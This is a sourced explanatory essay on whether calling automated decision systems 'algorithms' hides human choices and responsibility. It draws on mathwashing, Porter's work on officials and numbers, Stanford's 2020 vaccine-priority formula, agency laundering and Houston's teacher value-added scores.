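# Does the word "algorithm" hide human decisions behind the authority of mathematics?

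## What "algorithm" means and what the charge against the word is

In computer science, an algorithm is a finite set of exact steps for solving a problem. In the news, politics and everyday talk, the word covers almost any computer system that ranks, scores or makes decisions about people. Lenders use such systems to assess loan applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers to sift job applicants. Critics object to the word as well as the systems. They argue that when an institution attributes a decision to "the algorithm", its staff's choices look like neutral mathematics and nobody has to answer for them.

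The complaint is still current. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) describes a "widespread belief that algorithms embody pure objectivity" and attributes it to the systems being computational. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) devotes a lecture to the same belief among mathematicians, who often build tools for policing and sentencing to take human subjectivity out of the decision. It argues that in some circumstances these tools are more biased than the human procedures they replace.

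### The senses of the word

In the strict sense, an algorithm is "a finite set of well-defined rules for the solution of a problem", a 1990 definition from the engineering body IEEE that the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) quotes in *Fuck the Algorithm*. It does not need a computer. The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Power* gives long division and a recipe as examples. The computer scientist Samuel Rebelsky thinks first of Quicksort, which puts a list in order, and of binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list. Mathematicians can prove that both work. Several algorithms can do the same job. Bubble sort and shell sort, which the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie (2014) uses as examples in *Algorithm*, both put words into alphabetical order, and engineers choose between them on grounds such as speed and memory use.

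Statisticians separate the algorithm from what it produces. In an essay for MIT Technology Review by Kristian Lum and Rumman Chowdhury, which FlowingData excerpts, the algorithm is the set of instructions a computer follows to learn from data, and the model is the structured information that results. A spam filter shows the difference. Engineers collect thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and a learning algorithm works through them to find which features go with which label. The outcome may be a list of weights, meaning numbers by which to multiply each feature of a new message. That list is the model. Run the same algorithm on a different pile of messages and a different model comes out. (Gillespie describes an older engineering usage in which "model" means the formal statement of the problem, drawn up before anyone picks an algorithm.)

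So when a mathematician can prove something correct, it is usually the learning procedure rather than the model that scores people. This is why news stories about biased algorithms surprised Rebelsky. When he looked into them, he found decision rules that another program had generated, and he would call those rules heuristics. He agreed that they were biased and that someone should be accountable for them.

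The public sense is wider still. Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming writing for Communications of the ACM, distinguishes the "i-algorithm" (for "imperative structure") from the "j-algorithm" (for "judge"). The i-algorithm is the abstract procedure that computer scientists study, as free of prejudice as a can opener. The j-algorithm is what the public has in mind, a mysterious agent that seems full of opinions and makes dubious decisions about parole and loans. People turn the first into the second when they pick the features, select the data, program the ranking, decide how to deploy and label the result, and interpret it. The historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi, in *How Social Media's Giant Algorithm Shapes our Feeds*, noticed the same gap in newspapers, where the word suggested something sinister. He wondered whether readers would come to picture the monster in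 the film "The Blob".

Stinson uses "algorithm" in a sense between these two, to mean a set of rules together with the task somebody applies it to. We can then ask whether an algorithm suits one job but is unfair in another, a question that would sound absurd if the word meant pure logic and trivial if it meant a whole bureaucracy. Lawmakers have mostly been concerned with the whole bureaucracy. Despite its title, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, regulates the "automated decisionmaking system". beSpacific's *What is an "algorithm"?* quotes the bill, which defines such a system as a computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers or "facilitates human decision making". "Automated decision system" is a clearer name for most of what the public is arguing about, and it includes systems that only advise.

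### A scoring tool in five lines

An invented example shows where the choices sit. A delivery firm receives more applications for warehouse jobs than its managers can read, so it adopts these rules:

1. Give 2 points for each full year of past employment, up to a maximum of 10.
2. Add 5 points for a school-leaving certificate.
3. Subtract 4 points for any gap in employment longer than six months.
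4. List applicants from the highest total to the lowest, with ties in alphabetical order.
5. Going down the list, interview everyone with 10 points or more until the interview slots run out.

A clerk could do this with a pencil. Once the firm puts it on a computer, it is a scoring tool, an automated decision system that gives a person a number, rank or category. Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote the 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, thinks even a tool this crude can represent the systems that worry people. In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she argues that what makes systems frightening is their secrecy, their unaccountability and the lack of any way to opt out, not their complexity. Some of the worst systems in her book were questionnaires that added up points.

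The tool's target is the quantity its builders want it to predict. The firm wants good workers but has no record of who is good, so it uses staying at least twelve months, which the payroll shows. The weights are the 2, the 5 and the 4. The threshold is 10, the score at which treatment changes. If a manager may still interview someone who scores below 10, that power is an override.

An applicant with four years of employment, a certificate and an eight-month gap spent caring for a parent scores 8 + 5 − 4 = 9 and gets no interview. She would have got one if the firm had deducted 3 points for the gap instead of 4, or set the threshold at 9 instead of 10. If the firm had chosen accurate packing as its target, it might have found no reason to penalise a gap at all. The arithmetic is correct in every version, so the firm has to choose between them on other grounds.

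The firm could instead use a learning algorithm to find the weights that best predict, from the records of its last 500 employees, who stayed a year. No manager would then have picked the 4, but managers would still have picked the target, the records and the threshold. If earlier supervisors had made life hard for employees with caring duties, the effects would show up in the records and therefore in the weights. O'Neil (2025) illustrates the choice of target with the meals she cooks for her family. Her idea of a successful meal differs from her son's, and over the months the two ideas would lead to very different menus.

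Setting a threshold means trading one kind of mistake for another. *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, O'Neil's 2017 essay for Cato Unbound, gives the example of a tool that flags families for suspected child abuse. A low threshold sends investigators to innocent families, some of whom may lose a child, while a high one leaves some abused children in danger. Before the tool can work, somebody has to decide how many wrongly suspected families to accept to avoid missing one abused child, and O'Neil thinks data scientists should not decide this on society's behalf.

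Even the fourth line of the firm's rules contains a decision. Breaking ties alphabetically affects who gets an interview if the slots run out, whereas the choice between bubble sort and shell sort does not. Stinson describes a real case. School boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order for the 2020/2021 school year, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson calculated from the 2000 US census that 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, against 0.75 per cent of white people. Alphabetical order would have been harmless where everyone gets what they came for, such as a badge at a conference registration desk.

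### Euphemism and "mathwashing"

A euphemism is a mild or respectable expression that a speaker uses in place of a plainer one that would invite objection, as when an employer "lets go" of staff. The delivery firm could truthfully write to its rejected applicant, "Our algorithm did not select your application." It could just as truthfully write that managers decided to take four points off anyone with a long gap in employment, and that this left her one point short. Only the second letter tells her which decision she could dispute and who made it.

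"Algorithm" works as a euphemism only if it replaces a plainer description, the change removes something the hearer would have objected to, and the hearer doesn't mentally restore it. The last condition depends on the audience, so nobody can establish it by studying the word. Intent is a separate matter, since the clerk who writes the first letter may just be using the word everyone else uses. The word's bad reputation also complicates the charge. Ceruzzi's newspaper readers were supposed to find it menacing, and in 2020 British students angry about computer-assigned exam grades shouted the slogan that Stinson took for a title. The word doesn't soothe people when it alarms them, but it may still draw their anger away from whoever set the rules.

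The usual name for the practice is "mathwashing", modelled on "whitewashing". Word Spy's dictionary entry *mathwash* gives a tweet by Fred Benenson on 9 May 2016 as the earliest known use. Benenson says on his website that he was the second employee of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter and its vice-president of data. In the tweet, he called the problem "definitional" and wrote that "algorithm" had been "used to mathwash functionality that would otherwise be considered arbitrary with objectivity". Within three days, other Twitter users were offering their own definitions.

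In the same week, Facebook faced a public row over Trending Topics, a list of popular news stories on its site. Journalists had been making editorial selections for the list, and a US Senate committee had written to the company with questions about political influence (Fortune, 2016). Fortune thought the list was a distraction, because people had also programmed the ranking system behind the main news feed, which made the same sort of selections every minute of the day. In *Information About Trending Topics*, Facebook began its answer to a question about bias with the algorithm, which "optimizes for popularity and frequency on Facebook". In the same sentence, Facebook said the algorithm surfaces topics "eligible for review", and it was the journalists who reviewed them.

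Two years before the term was coined, Gillespie had already argued that technology companies find the word "algorithm" useful because it suggests logic, impartiality and consistency, and because it lets them blame an unwelcome result on something separate from themselves.

Definitions of mathwashing have since diverged. Word Spy defines it as using mathematics or logic to make something subjective look objective. Cambridge Mathematics, writing about Covid-19 figures, extends it to justifying a course of action by appeal to mathematical authority, and gives the word "model" as an example. A definition that Marco Fioretti quotes in *Always beware of mathwashing!* adds that companies can "avoid responsibility by hiding behind" algorithms. These definitions share the idea of presenting a decision as objective because mathematics was used to reach it. A definition cannot show whether audiences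 believe the presentation or whether anyone escapes blame through it.

### Four separate claims

The charge against the word breaks into four claims.

1. Human choices fix the result.
2. Calling the result the work of an algorithm hides those choices.
3. People accept the result more readily because of the name or the mathematics.
4. The people who made the choices answer for less than they otherwise would.

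Any of these can be true while the one next to it is false. The delivery firm might print its five rules on the application form, with the names of the managers who wrote them. Human choices would still determine the result, but nothing would be hidden. Or the firm might keep the rules secret from applicants, who think the scores are rubbish anyway. Accepting a score here means believing it is right or fair, so an applicant who just applies elsewhere has not accepted it. Applicants might also trust the score completely while a tribunal still makes the managers justify the four-point deduction. And everyone might despise the score while no manager ever has to explain it, which is close to what some philosophers call agency laundering.

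Showing that a system contains human choices does not show that those choices were bad. A contributor at Santa Clara University proposes talking about the "subjectivity" in these systems instead of their "bias". The firm's threshold of 10 is subjective in this sense whether or not it treats any group unfairly. Stinson similarly distinguishes where in a system a bias arises from who is responsible for it. Finding that the fault lies in the data does not settle whether the people who gathered the data were careless. Responsibility can also be divided among many people in an organisation. According to Social Science Space (2018), the anthropologist Nick Seaver found that programmers at technology companies felt estranged from the systems they worked on, partly because each handled only a small piece.

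Writers on this question disagree about different parts of the charge. Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor, comes closest to rejecting the premise about human choices. In an article quoted by Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2020), he calls algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", although someone must still choose the target of even an unbiased tool. Princeton CITP's *Algorithms can be more accountable than people* disputes both that algorithms hide decisions and that they reduce accountability, arguing that a formal process is easier to examine than a person's judgement. Gillespie believes that algorithms have a particular cultural authority but doubts that it always exceeds that of a respected expert. Hill grants that people make the choices and that the word gives them excuses, but objects that critics who blame "the algorithm" give them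 the same excuses.

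## The critics' case that mathematics lends human choices unearned authority

### An opinion embedded in mathematics

Cathy O'Neil worked as a mathematical analyst in finance before she became a data scientist. In a talk for the RSA, a London society that hosts public lectures, she said that in data science she found companies presenting algorithms as objective fact, which she considered a lie. She thought it more accurate to call an algorithm "an opinion embedded in math".

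The opinions are the builder's own views about data, success and how serious mistakes are, like those of the delivery firm's managers. O'Neil thinks builders can't avoid putting such opinions into their algorithms. She objects to how institutions describe the algorithms afterwards, and to who gets to define success. Companies usually define it as profit, and the people who receive the scores had no say in that. If someone claims that algorithms make things objective, she advises replying that they "make things work for the builders of algorithms".

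Data can also carry opinions into an algorithm, even if nobody on the project holds them. O'Neil's example in Cato Unbound is the medical school at St George's Hospital in London, which automated its admissions using records of its own past decisions. Those decisions had been sexist and xenophobic, so the automated ones were too, to the school's surprise. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues more generally that a formula applied to a biased input passes the bias on. Suppose past selectors marked women down by b points, and a formula multiplies the selectors' marks by a weight w. Every woman's score then comes out w × b too low, even though the multiplication is correct and treats everyone the same way.

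O'Neil argues that people defer to scores because mathematics intimidates them. She writes that administrators told thousands of American teachers "it's math, you wouldn't understand it" about their value-added scores, which are statistical estimates of how much each teacher improved pupils' results. Tenure and jobs depended on these scores, and teachers in Houston went to court over theirs. In *The potential for harm when algorithms take over bureaucracies and policies* (2024), an interview with an Argentine journal, she says people are "awed by pseudoscientific jargon or pseudomathematical arguments", come to trust what awes them, and then concede authority to it. She thinks her training spared her this reaction, so she keeps asking other people why they trust these things.

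In the same interview she remarks that people blindly trusted what was called "big data" when she wrote her book and is now called "AI". On her account, "algorithm" has no special power. Any technical label will do if it stops people from arguing with a manager's opinion once that opinion is presented as a number. She also limits her claim, noting that powerful institutions had other tools before this one and that she expects them to have others later.

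### Why the builders think they are impartial

Many people who build scoring tools sincerely believe the tools are neutral, though O'Neil's critics sometimes mistake her argument for an accusation that programmers commit fraud. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, has spent years trying to talk students out of the belief that such tools are neutral. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* sets out the course he has taught since 2016, including an exercise on plagiarism. Groups of about five students have five minutes to design an *impartial* algorithm that detects copying in essays. They typically pick a collection of texts to compare the essays with, choose a number N, and look for identical strings of length N.

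Chiodo then asks the students whose definition of plagiarism they used, why 20 words is the right length for a match, and what happens if somebody knows how the algorithm works. Students tend to think this knowledge makes no difference, until he points out that a cheat can translate from another language or break up each match just before it reaches length N. With N set at 20 words, the algorithm misses a student who inserts a spare word after every nineteen copied ones, but flags a student who quotes one long sentence and forgets the quotation marks. Because the matching treats every student's text the same way, it is easy to assume that the whole design is impartial.

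PageRank, the method by which Google's founders first ranked web pages, shows more exactly where proof ends and choice begins. Each page has a value, which it shares equally among the pages it links to. The value of page i is therefore the sum of what it receives:

v_i = Σ v_j / n_j

Here the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and n_j is the number of links on page j. Any solution gives a ranking, but there may be several solutions, especially if parts of the web have no links between them. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page solved this in 1998 by adding a second rule, under which each page shares its value equally with every page on the web. The link rule has weight d and the second rule has weight 1 − d. Mathematicians can prove that for any d between 0 and 1 there is exactly one solution whose values add up to 1, but they cannot prove what d should be. Brin and Page usually set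 it at 0.85, a figure Chiodo calls "somewhat arbitrary", and a different value could change the order of the pages.

Chiodo contrasts this with working out interest payments, where a correct method does exist. A mathematician who has mostly met problems of that kind may well expect a ranking problem to have a correct answer too. His evidence is his observations of students who chose to attend an optional course, so it doesn't show how common the belief is in the profession. But *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025), a discussion of the Cambridge project, agrees that many mathematicians feel their subject to be value-free. It also includes a dissent from a mathematician who accepts that mathematical work can do harm but thinks general ethics already covers it. On that view, choosing N raises the same questions as any other rule about cheating. The critics can concede this, since they need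 only show that the people who choose N believe they are doing mathematics and tell everyone else so.

### Money laundering for bias

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski is less charitable about motives. In *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), a talk to social scientists posted on his site Idle Words, he described machine learning as "like money laundering for bias". A launderer passes the proceeds of crime through an honest-looking business to make them look legitimate. In Ceglowski's version, present inequalities go in as data and come out as results with "the aura of logical inevitability". The comparison requires the bias to survive the process, as it did at St George's, and the people who see the results to lose track of where it came from. St George's is weaker evidence for the second condition, because somebody there noticed.

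Ceglowski thinks programmers like control but would rather not take responsibility for it. Outsiders can accuse them of rigging an algorithm for their own benefit, because somebody wrote each of its rules. With machine learning, the rules come from the data, so the programmers can disclaim them. In 2016, then, he used "algorithm" for the kind of system its programmers could be blamed for, and presented machine learning as a way to avoid that blame. Three years later he used the word differently. Willison (2019) quotes him on companies that dislike limits on discrimination and lending, and that use machine learning as "a way to blame mathematical algorithms" for their wish to avoid rules everyone else has to follow. He was describing the same practice, but now the blame fell on the algorithm instead of the people behind it. Together with O'Neil's remark about "AI", this suggests that the critics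 would do better to base their case on the appearance of mathematics than on one word.

### Officials who decide without seeming to

O'Neil and Ceglowski explain why people might defer to numbers, while the historian Theodore Porter asks why officials use them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argues that officials with little authority of their own use calculation to make decisions without seeming to decide. He restated the argument a year later in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Porter thinks people who rely on numbers in government and social science are at least as much like accountants as like physicists, whom they are commonly thought to be imitating. In his view, professions adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders do not trust their judgement.

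Porter's first case is accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that numbers alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that investors would do better to rely on professional opinion. But regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything. Porter suggests that we might define an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in public matters, and by that definition accountants are not one. They still use judgement, but "the appearance of merely performing routine computations" conceals it.

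Disputes over its figures also pushed the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, toward uniform methods. A law of 1936 allowed a flood-control project to go ahead only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to attack the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and assumed interest rate. The fight over the Kings River in California was worse. A presidential directive had made the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits the test of whether the Corps or its rival, the Bureau of Reclamation, would build a large dam. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got different answers, and they fought in public for more than a decade. Officials concluded that only uniform methods would prevent another such quarrel. Porter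 calls the resulting authority "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", since people let economists near important decisions on the understanding that the economists are only following the rules.

This means an official may adopt a formula without bad faith, because she fears that any decision she makes in her own name will look like favouritism, and she may be right. But the history also partly counts against the critics' case. The railways won few disputes with the Corps, but the published method gave them something to challenge, and their questions made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion. Porter does not oppose rules either. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, he notes that personal discretion works especially badly for people whom others are likely to see as different, and he would like professionals to be able to temper rules with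 judgement.

### Stanford's vaccine ranking

In an MIT Technology Review essay, the statistician Kristian Lum and the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury argue that calling a decision-making system an "algorithm" is often a way to deflect accountability for human decisions. In the passage that FlowingData reproduces, they add that an algorithm's effects also depend on the data and on the setting where people use the result, so the instructions are usually not the only thing to blame. One of their examples is the ranking that Stanford Medicine used in December 2020 to decide which of its staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines.

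Each employee had a score between 0 and 3.48, and higher scores went first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). Staff earned points in the three categories that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists in its entry on the case: age, job, and the guidelines of the California Department of Public Health. Age points favoured people over 65 and under 25. For the job points, BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) gives three measures:

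- the prevalence of Covid-19 in the employee's job role and department
- the percentage of tests that were positive in that role and department
- the tests collected from that job role, as a percentage of all tests collected at Stanford

BigDATAwire found the first two measures "oddly similar", though they divide by different numbers. A study on a Stanford Health Care page found that 142 of 24,081 employees tested positive between March and mid-June 2020, a prevalence of 0.59 per cent. The positivity rate was higher, at 1.84 per cent, because it leaves out everyone who never took a test. These may not be the figures used in the ranking. The third measure is stranger, because a job role with many people produces many tests even if none of them is at special risk, so employees gained points partly for belonging to a large group.

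Residents are qualified doctors who are still in specialist training. At Stanford they move from unit to unit, so they had no single "location" to enter into the calculation. Palo Alto Online obtained an email explaining that they therefore received zero points for location, and fewer points than their seniors for age. Few would have qualified for the bonus for under-25s, since most people finish medical school after that age. Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) puts the number of residents at about 1,300. Seven of them made the list for the first 5,000 doses, whereas a random draw among Stanford's roughly 24,000 employees would have been expected to give residents about 270. That same week, the hospital was asking residents to volunteer for intensive care. The list included some senior doctors who had been seeing patients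 by video from home.

An invented calculation shows how the two disadvantages combined. Suppose age could bring up to 1 point and the job measures up to 1 more. A 68-year-old doctor who works from home gets 1 for age and 0.4 for the ward listed on her file, for a total of 1.4. A 29-year-old resident who spends his nights on that same ward gets 0.2 for age and nothing for his job, because his file lists no location. Correcting the file would raise him to 0.6, still well behind her. The blank location looks like an oversight, but it accounts for only 0.4 of the original 1.2-point gap. The other 0.8 comes from the weight on age, which was a policy. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, gave a similar account of the real ranking. She wrote that most residents came within the first 10,000 doses, but that the leadership "did not recognize" that age would keep nearly all of them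 out of the first 5,000.

People made a choice, or let a default stand, at every stage:

| Decision | What Stanford did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Apparently gave priority to preventing deaths | Give priority to preventing infections |
| Measure of exposure | Used figures for the employee's role and department | Ask where each person was working that month |
| Blank location | Gave zero points | Use an average, or telephone the department |
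| Age | Favoured over-65s and under-25s | Count age only among staff who met patients |
| Weights | Let age outweigh contact with patients | Put contact with Covid-19 patients first |
| Designers | Left residents out of the discussion | Include somebody from each group of staff |
| Release | Published the list without a trial | Count who was on it first |

The first row is an inference. *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) relied on outside experts and a Stanford fellow to infer the formula's purpose, because Stanford did not answer the reporters' questions. This row matters more than the others because a hospital that wants to prevent deaths has a respectable reason to favour a 68-year-old, but that reason fails if the 68-year-old never meets a patient. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist interviewed for the article, thought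 favouring such staff was the basic mistake. He also thought a trial would have exposed it at once. The hospital could have emailed the tool to staff, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and checked who ranked highest.

Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, came close to making the critics' argument when he told The Stanford Daily that Stanford's variables resembled those of other hospitals and that the order depended on the weight given to each variable. Giving more weight to people likely to die of the disease would push younger staff back, while giving more to those treating Covid-19 patients would push someone else back, perhaps at the expense of other fairness goals. Stanford had to decide which of these groups should wait, because no calculation could settle that.

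Other hospitals made the choice openly. At the University of California, San Francisco, doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone who worked in the riskiest areas, including cleaners, into one priority group. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there were nurses and residents, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital chain, never considered an algorithm. Stephen Parodi, who led its response to the pandemic, said it could not delegate the decision to anyone but its experts. Porter's accountants had lost this kind of discretion. Stanford's leaders were senior doctors too and presumably had as much of it as Parodi, so weak authority cannot be the whole reason they chose a formula. Perhaps they felt weak in this one matter, since anyone who ranks colleagues by hand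 can be accused of favoring friends.

### "A very complex algorithm"

On Friday 18 December, residents turned a photo opportunity for the first vaccinations into a protest. Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work." MIT Technology Review reported that hospital leaders blamed "a very complex algorithm". Karen Hao, one of the reporters on that story, disputed the complexity in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021). She called the system a set of rules turned into numbers and said researchers had been arguing over whether it counted as an algorithm at all. Most of the hospitals she contacted looked only at an employee's department.

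People at Stanford wrote the instructions and a computer followed them, as with the delivery firm's five rules. No model was trained. Even so, the word "algorithm" seems to have made some readers think of something more sophisticated. The AI Incident Database describes the system as "a rules-based formula", but a few lines later in the same entry it lists the technique as "machine learning".

This is the best evidence in the case for what Lum and Chowdhury say about the word "algorithm". The word "complex" implied to the residents that the result was hard to foresee, although one look at the list would have been enough. "Our algorithm didn't work" blamed the algorithm, which had added up the points as instructed. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) singles out this attempt to hide behind complexity. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in hospital software,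 objected to officials talking "as if the algorithm has a mind of its own" when they had designed it themselves.

### What the critics still have to prove

Stanford's formula was full of human choices, but Stanford's leaders at first talked about it as though it were not. It is harder to say whether this hid anything. Reporters asked residents at the protest which administrators had decided to leave them out, and the residents did not know, according to an Independent story in the AI Incident Database. But Stanford had not told staff how it was allocating the doses. If it had called the formula "the vaccine committee's points system" and been just as secretive, the residents would have known just as little. Critics cannot separate the effect of the word "algorithm" from the effect of secrecy using one case in which both were present.

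The appeal to mathematics also failed to persuade its intended audience. "Algorithms suck!" one protester shouted back at Morrison, and another used the slogan that British students had shouted about their exam grades that summer. Wamsley reports in *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* that the chief residents had already written to the leadership, saying it was "pointing to an error in an algorithm". They understood that leaders had found the error on the Tuesday and chosen not to correct it before the list came out. Sehgal declined to say whether this was so, but said the first lists were drafts for review, which staff had taken as final. By the Friday a spokeswoman was accepting "complete responsibility", and by Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received their first dose. Nigam Shah, a professor of bioinformatics at Stanford,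 saw no concealment. He thought well-meaning people had wanted data to guide them and had made "an honest mistake".

O'Neil could fairly answer that hospital doctors are a poor test of her argument. They are numerate and organised, they could see who was working from home, and the hospital could not run without them. A teacher with a bad value-added score usually has none of these advantages, and a criminal defendant with a high risk score is even less likely to have them. Also, if a formula persuades everyone, nobody protests and no newspaper runs the story, so the famous cases are mostly ones in which the mathematics failed to convince people. Those cases can show that officials try to shelter behind a formula, but not how often this works. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people the same decision on the same grounds, tell some that an algorithm made it and others that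 a committee did, and ask both groups whether they accept it and whom they blame.

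## The argument that a system can be used to avoid answering for a decision

The Stanford residents did not believe in the vaccine formula, but on the day of their protest they still could not name the administrators who had left them out. A system can apparently shield the people behind it even when nobody thinks its results are right. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe one way this happens, which they call "agency laundering". Someone who launders her agency uses a system or process to obscure her responsibility for a decision, so that others cannot demand her reasons. Unlike much of the writing on the ethics of scoring, which concerns the people who receive scores, this account concerns the people who choose to use them.

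### Responsibility and the duty to give reasons

Rubel and his co-authors begin with a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a captain gets drunk and wrecks a ship. The captain has *role responsibility* because her job requires her to watch for storms and rocks and plot a course around them. Some duties of this kind belong to everybody, such as taking care with heavy machinery. She has *causal responsibility* because any proper explanation of the wreck would have to mention her drinking. She has *capacity responsibility* if she could deliberate about what she did and had access to the relevant facts. If a severe anxiety disorder drove her to drink, she caused the wreck but may have lacked this capacity. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if all three apply.

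Following the philosophers Angela Smith and Marina Oshana, they say this responsibility means that other people may properly ask the captain to justify what she did, and that she should be able to explain her reasons and intentions in terms they understand. An autopilot could steer the same ship, and we might find its performance impressive or baffling, but it would make no sense to resent the autopilot. It has no intentions to explain, so anyone who wants reasons has to ask the people who installed it.

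People can owe an explanation for a decision without being at fault. The delivery firm's managers may have had a good reason to deduct four points for a gap in employment, but they would still owe that reason to the applicant who lost an interview because of the deduction.

### The chair who hides behind a committee

Rubel and colleagues think people can hide where a decision came from, much as a money launderer hides the source of cash. In their invented example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish the study of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. She has the authority to do it herself, but the phlogiston scholars would be furious. She therefore hands the curriculum to a committee and fills it with people she knows will agree with her. When the scholars complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

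The definition has five conditions, and a person launders her agency only if she meets all of them:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She ensures that something else, such as a committee or a scoring tool, has some causal responsibility in that area.
3. She attributes morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
4. She thereby obscures how far she herself caused the results.
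5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for things she is responsible for.

The chair's colleagues will think they can only ask her why she delegated the decision, and they will learn nothing about her plan from her answer. The objection is that, even if abolishing the programme was right, she has prevented her colleagues from asking for her reasons in a matter that legitimately concerns them.

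They then change the chair's reason for delegating. The "democratic chair" also wants to end phlogiston studies and knows that any full committee would have a majority against the subject, but she delegates the decision because she believes departments should govern themselves. She too has given a committee a causal role and presented it as fair, and her colleagues may overlook her part in starting the review. The authors nevertheless acquit her on the fifth condition, because she only has to account for setting up the committee and can do so truthfully.

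These two chairs differ in why they delegated, which an outsider would struggle to detect, since their colleagues might see the same vote and hear the same announcement. Critics who accuse an institution of laundering therefore need evidence of why it adopted a system, such as minutes or emails, as well as evidence of how the system works. The paper leaves open whether someone can launder her agency by accident, and says that its definition seems to allow it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own example, in which little except intention separates the guilty chair from the innocent one.

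In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) use a shorter definition, whose last condition is that the person has obscured her authority. Their example is a business owner who hires a consultant, knowing that the consultant will recommend replacing older, better-paid staff with contractors. The shorter definition would probably cover the democratic chair too, so only the condition about failing to account for one's decisions excludes honest delegation.

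Neither the committee nor the consultant involves an algorithm, and the 2020 article acknowledges that the moral problem goes beyond algorithms. It also says that people trust mathematical models too much because of their "aura", but it cites O'Neil and others for this and does not test it. The argument about laundering does not depend on that claim, since a department chair can avoid questions without any mathematics, and a school district might avoid them with a score that its teachers despise.

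The ride-hailing company Uber provides two similar real cases. Its app reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings goal. Rubel and his co-authors find no laundering there, because Uber openly says the reminders are meant to encourage driving. The app also tells drivers when to expect "surge" fares, higher prices charged when passengers outnumber drivers. If enough drivers respond, the shortage ends and the higher fares disappear. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said of these fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and his co-authors count this as laundering, because Uber designed the pricing and sent the messages that helped end the surge.

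### Houston's teacher scores

The argument's main public example is the Houston Independent School District, whose teachers went to court over their value-added scores. The district used the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a method owned by the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). SAS compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands with thresholds at −2, −1, 1 and 2.

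If a teacher's pupils fell 2.97 points short of average growth, with a standard error of 1.5, her index would be −1.98 and her band "below". If they fell 3.03 points short, her index would be −2.02 and her band "well below", and the school board would count her as ineffective. An expert for the teachers told the court that there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district measured it with these scores wherever it could.

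The case clearly meets the first two conditions for laundering. The district was responsible for hiring and dismissing teachers, and it used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. In 2012, it made low value-added growth one of its reasons for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met it. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of the low-rated teachers left, or were "exited", in the district's word.

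The district also attributed morally relevant qualities to EVAAS. It defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress and, by using it to dismiss teachers, implied that the scores were good enough for that purpose.

It is harder to say whether the district obscured its own part. Rubel and colleagues argue that it did, because repeating that EVAAS measured pupils' progress distracted from the fact that it was firing teachers over results they did not control. In support, their 2020 article cites the American Statistical Association, which reported studies finding that teachers account for about 1 to 14 per cent of the variability in test scores. But a value-added model is meant to isolate the teacher's share, however small, so that figure doesn't settle the matter. One of the teachers' experts agreed under questioning that there was "pretty good evidence" that EVAAS scores correlate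 with a teacher's effect on test growth. The district had also put its policy in writing, so it hardly hid that it was using scores to remove teachers.

The figures for departures provide better evidence. Each year at least three-quarters of the low-rated teachers stayed, so a low score cannot fully explain why any particular teacher left. Some presumably left by choice, but someone decided which of the others had to go. Yet four teachers received letters saying that the board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them for a lack of student progress "and/or" low value-added scores. If a principal had other reasons for recommending their dismissal, the letters did not mention them.

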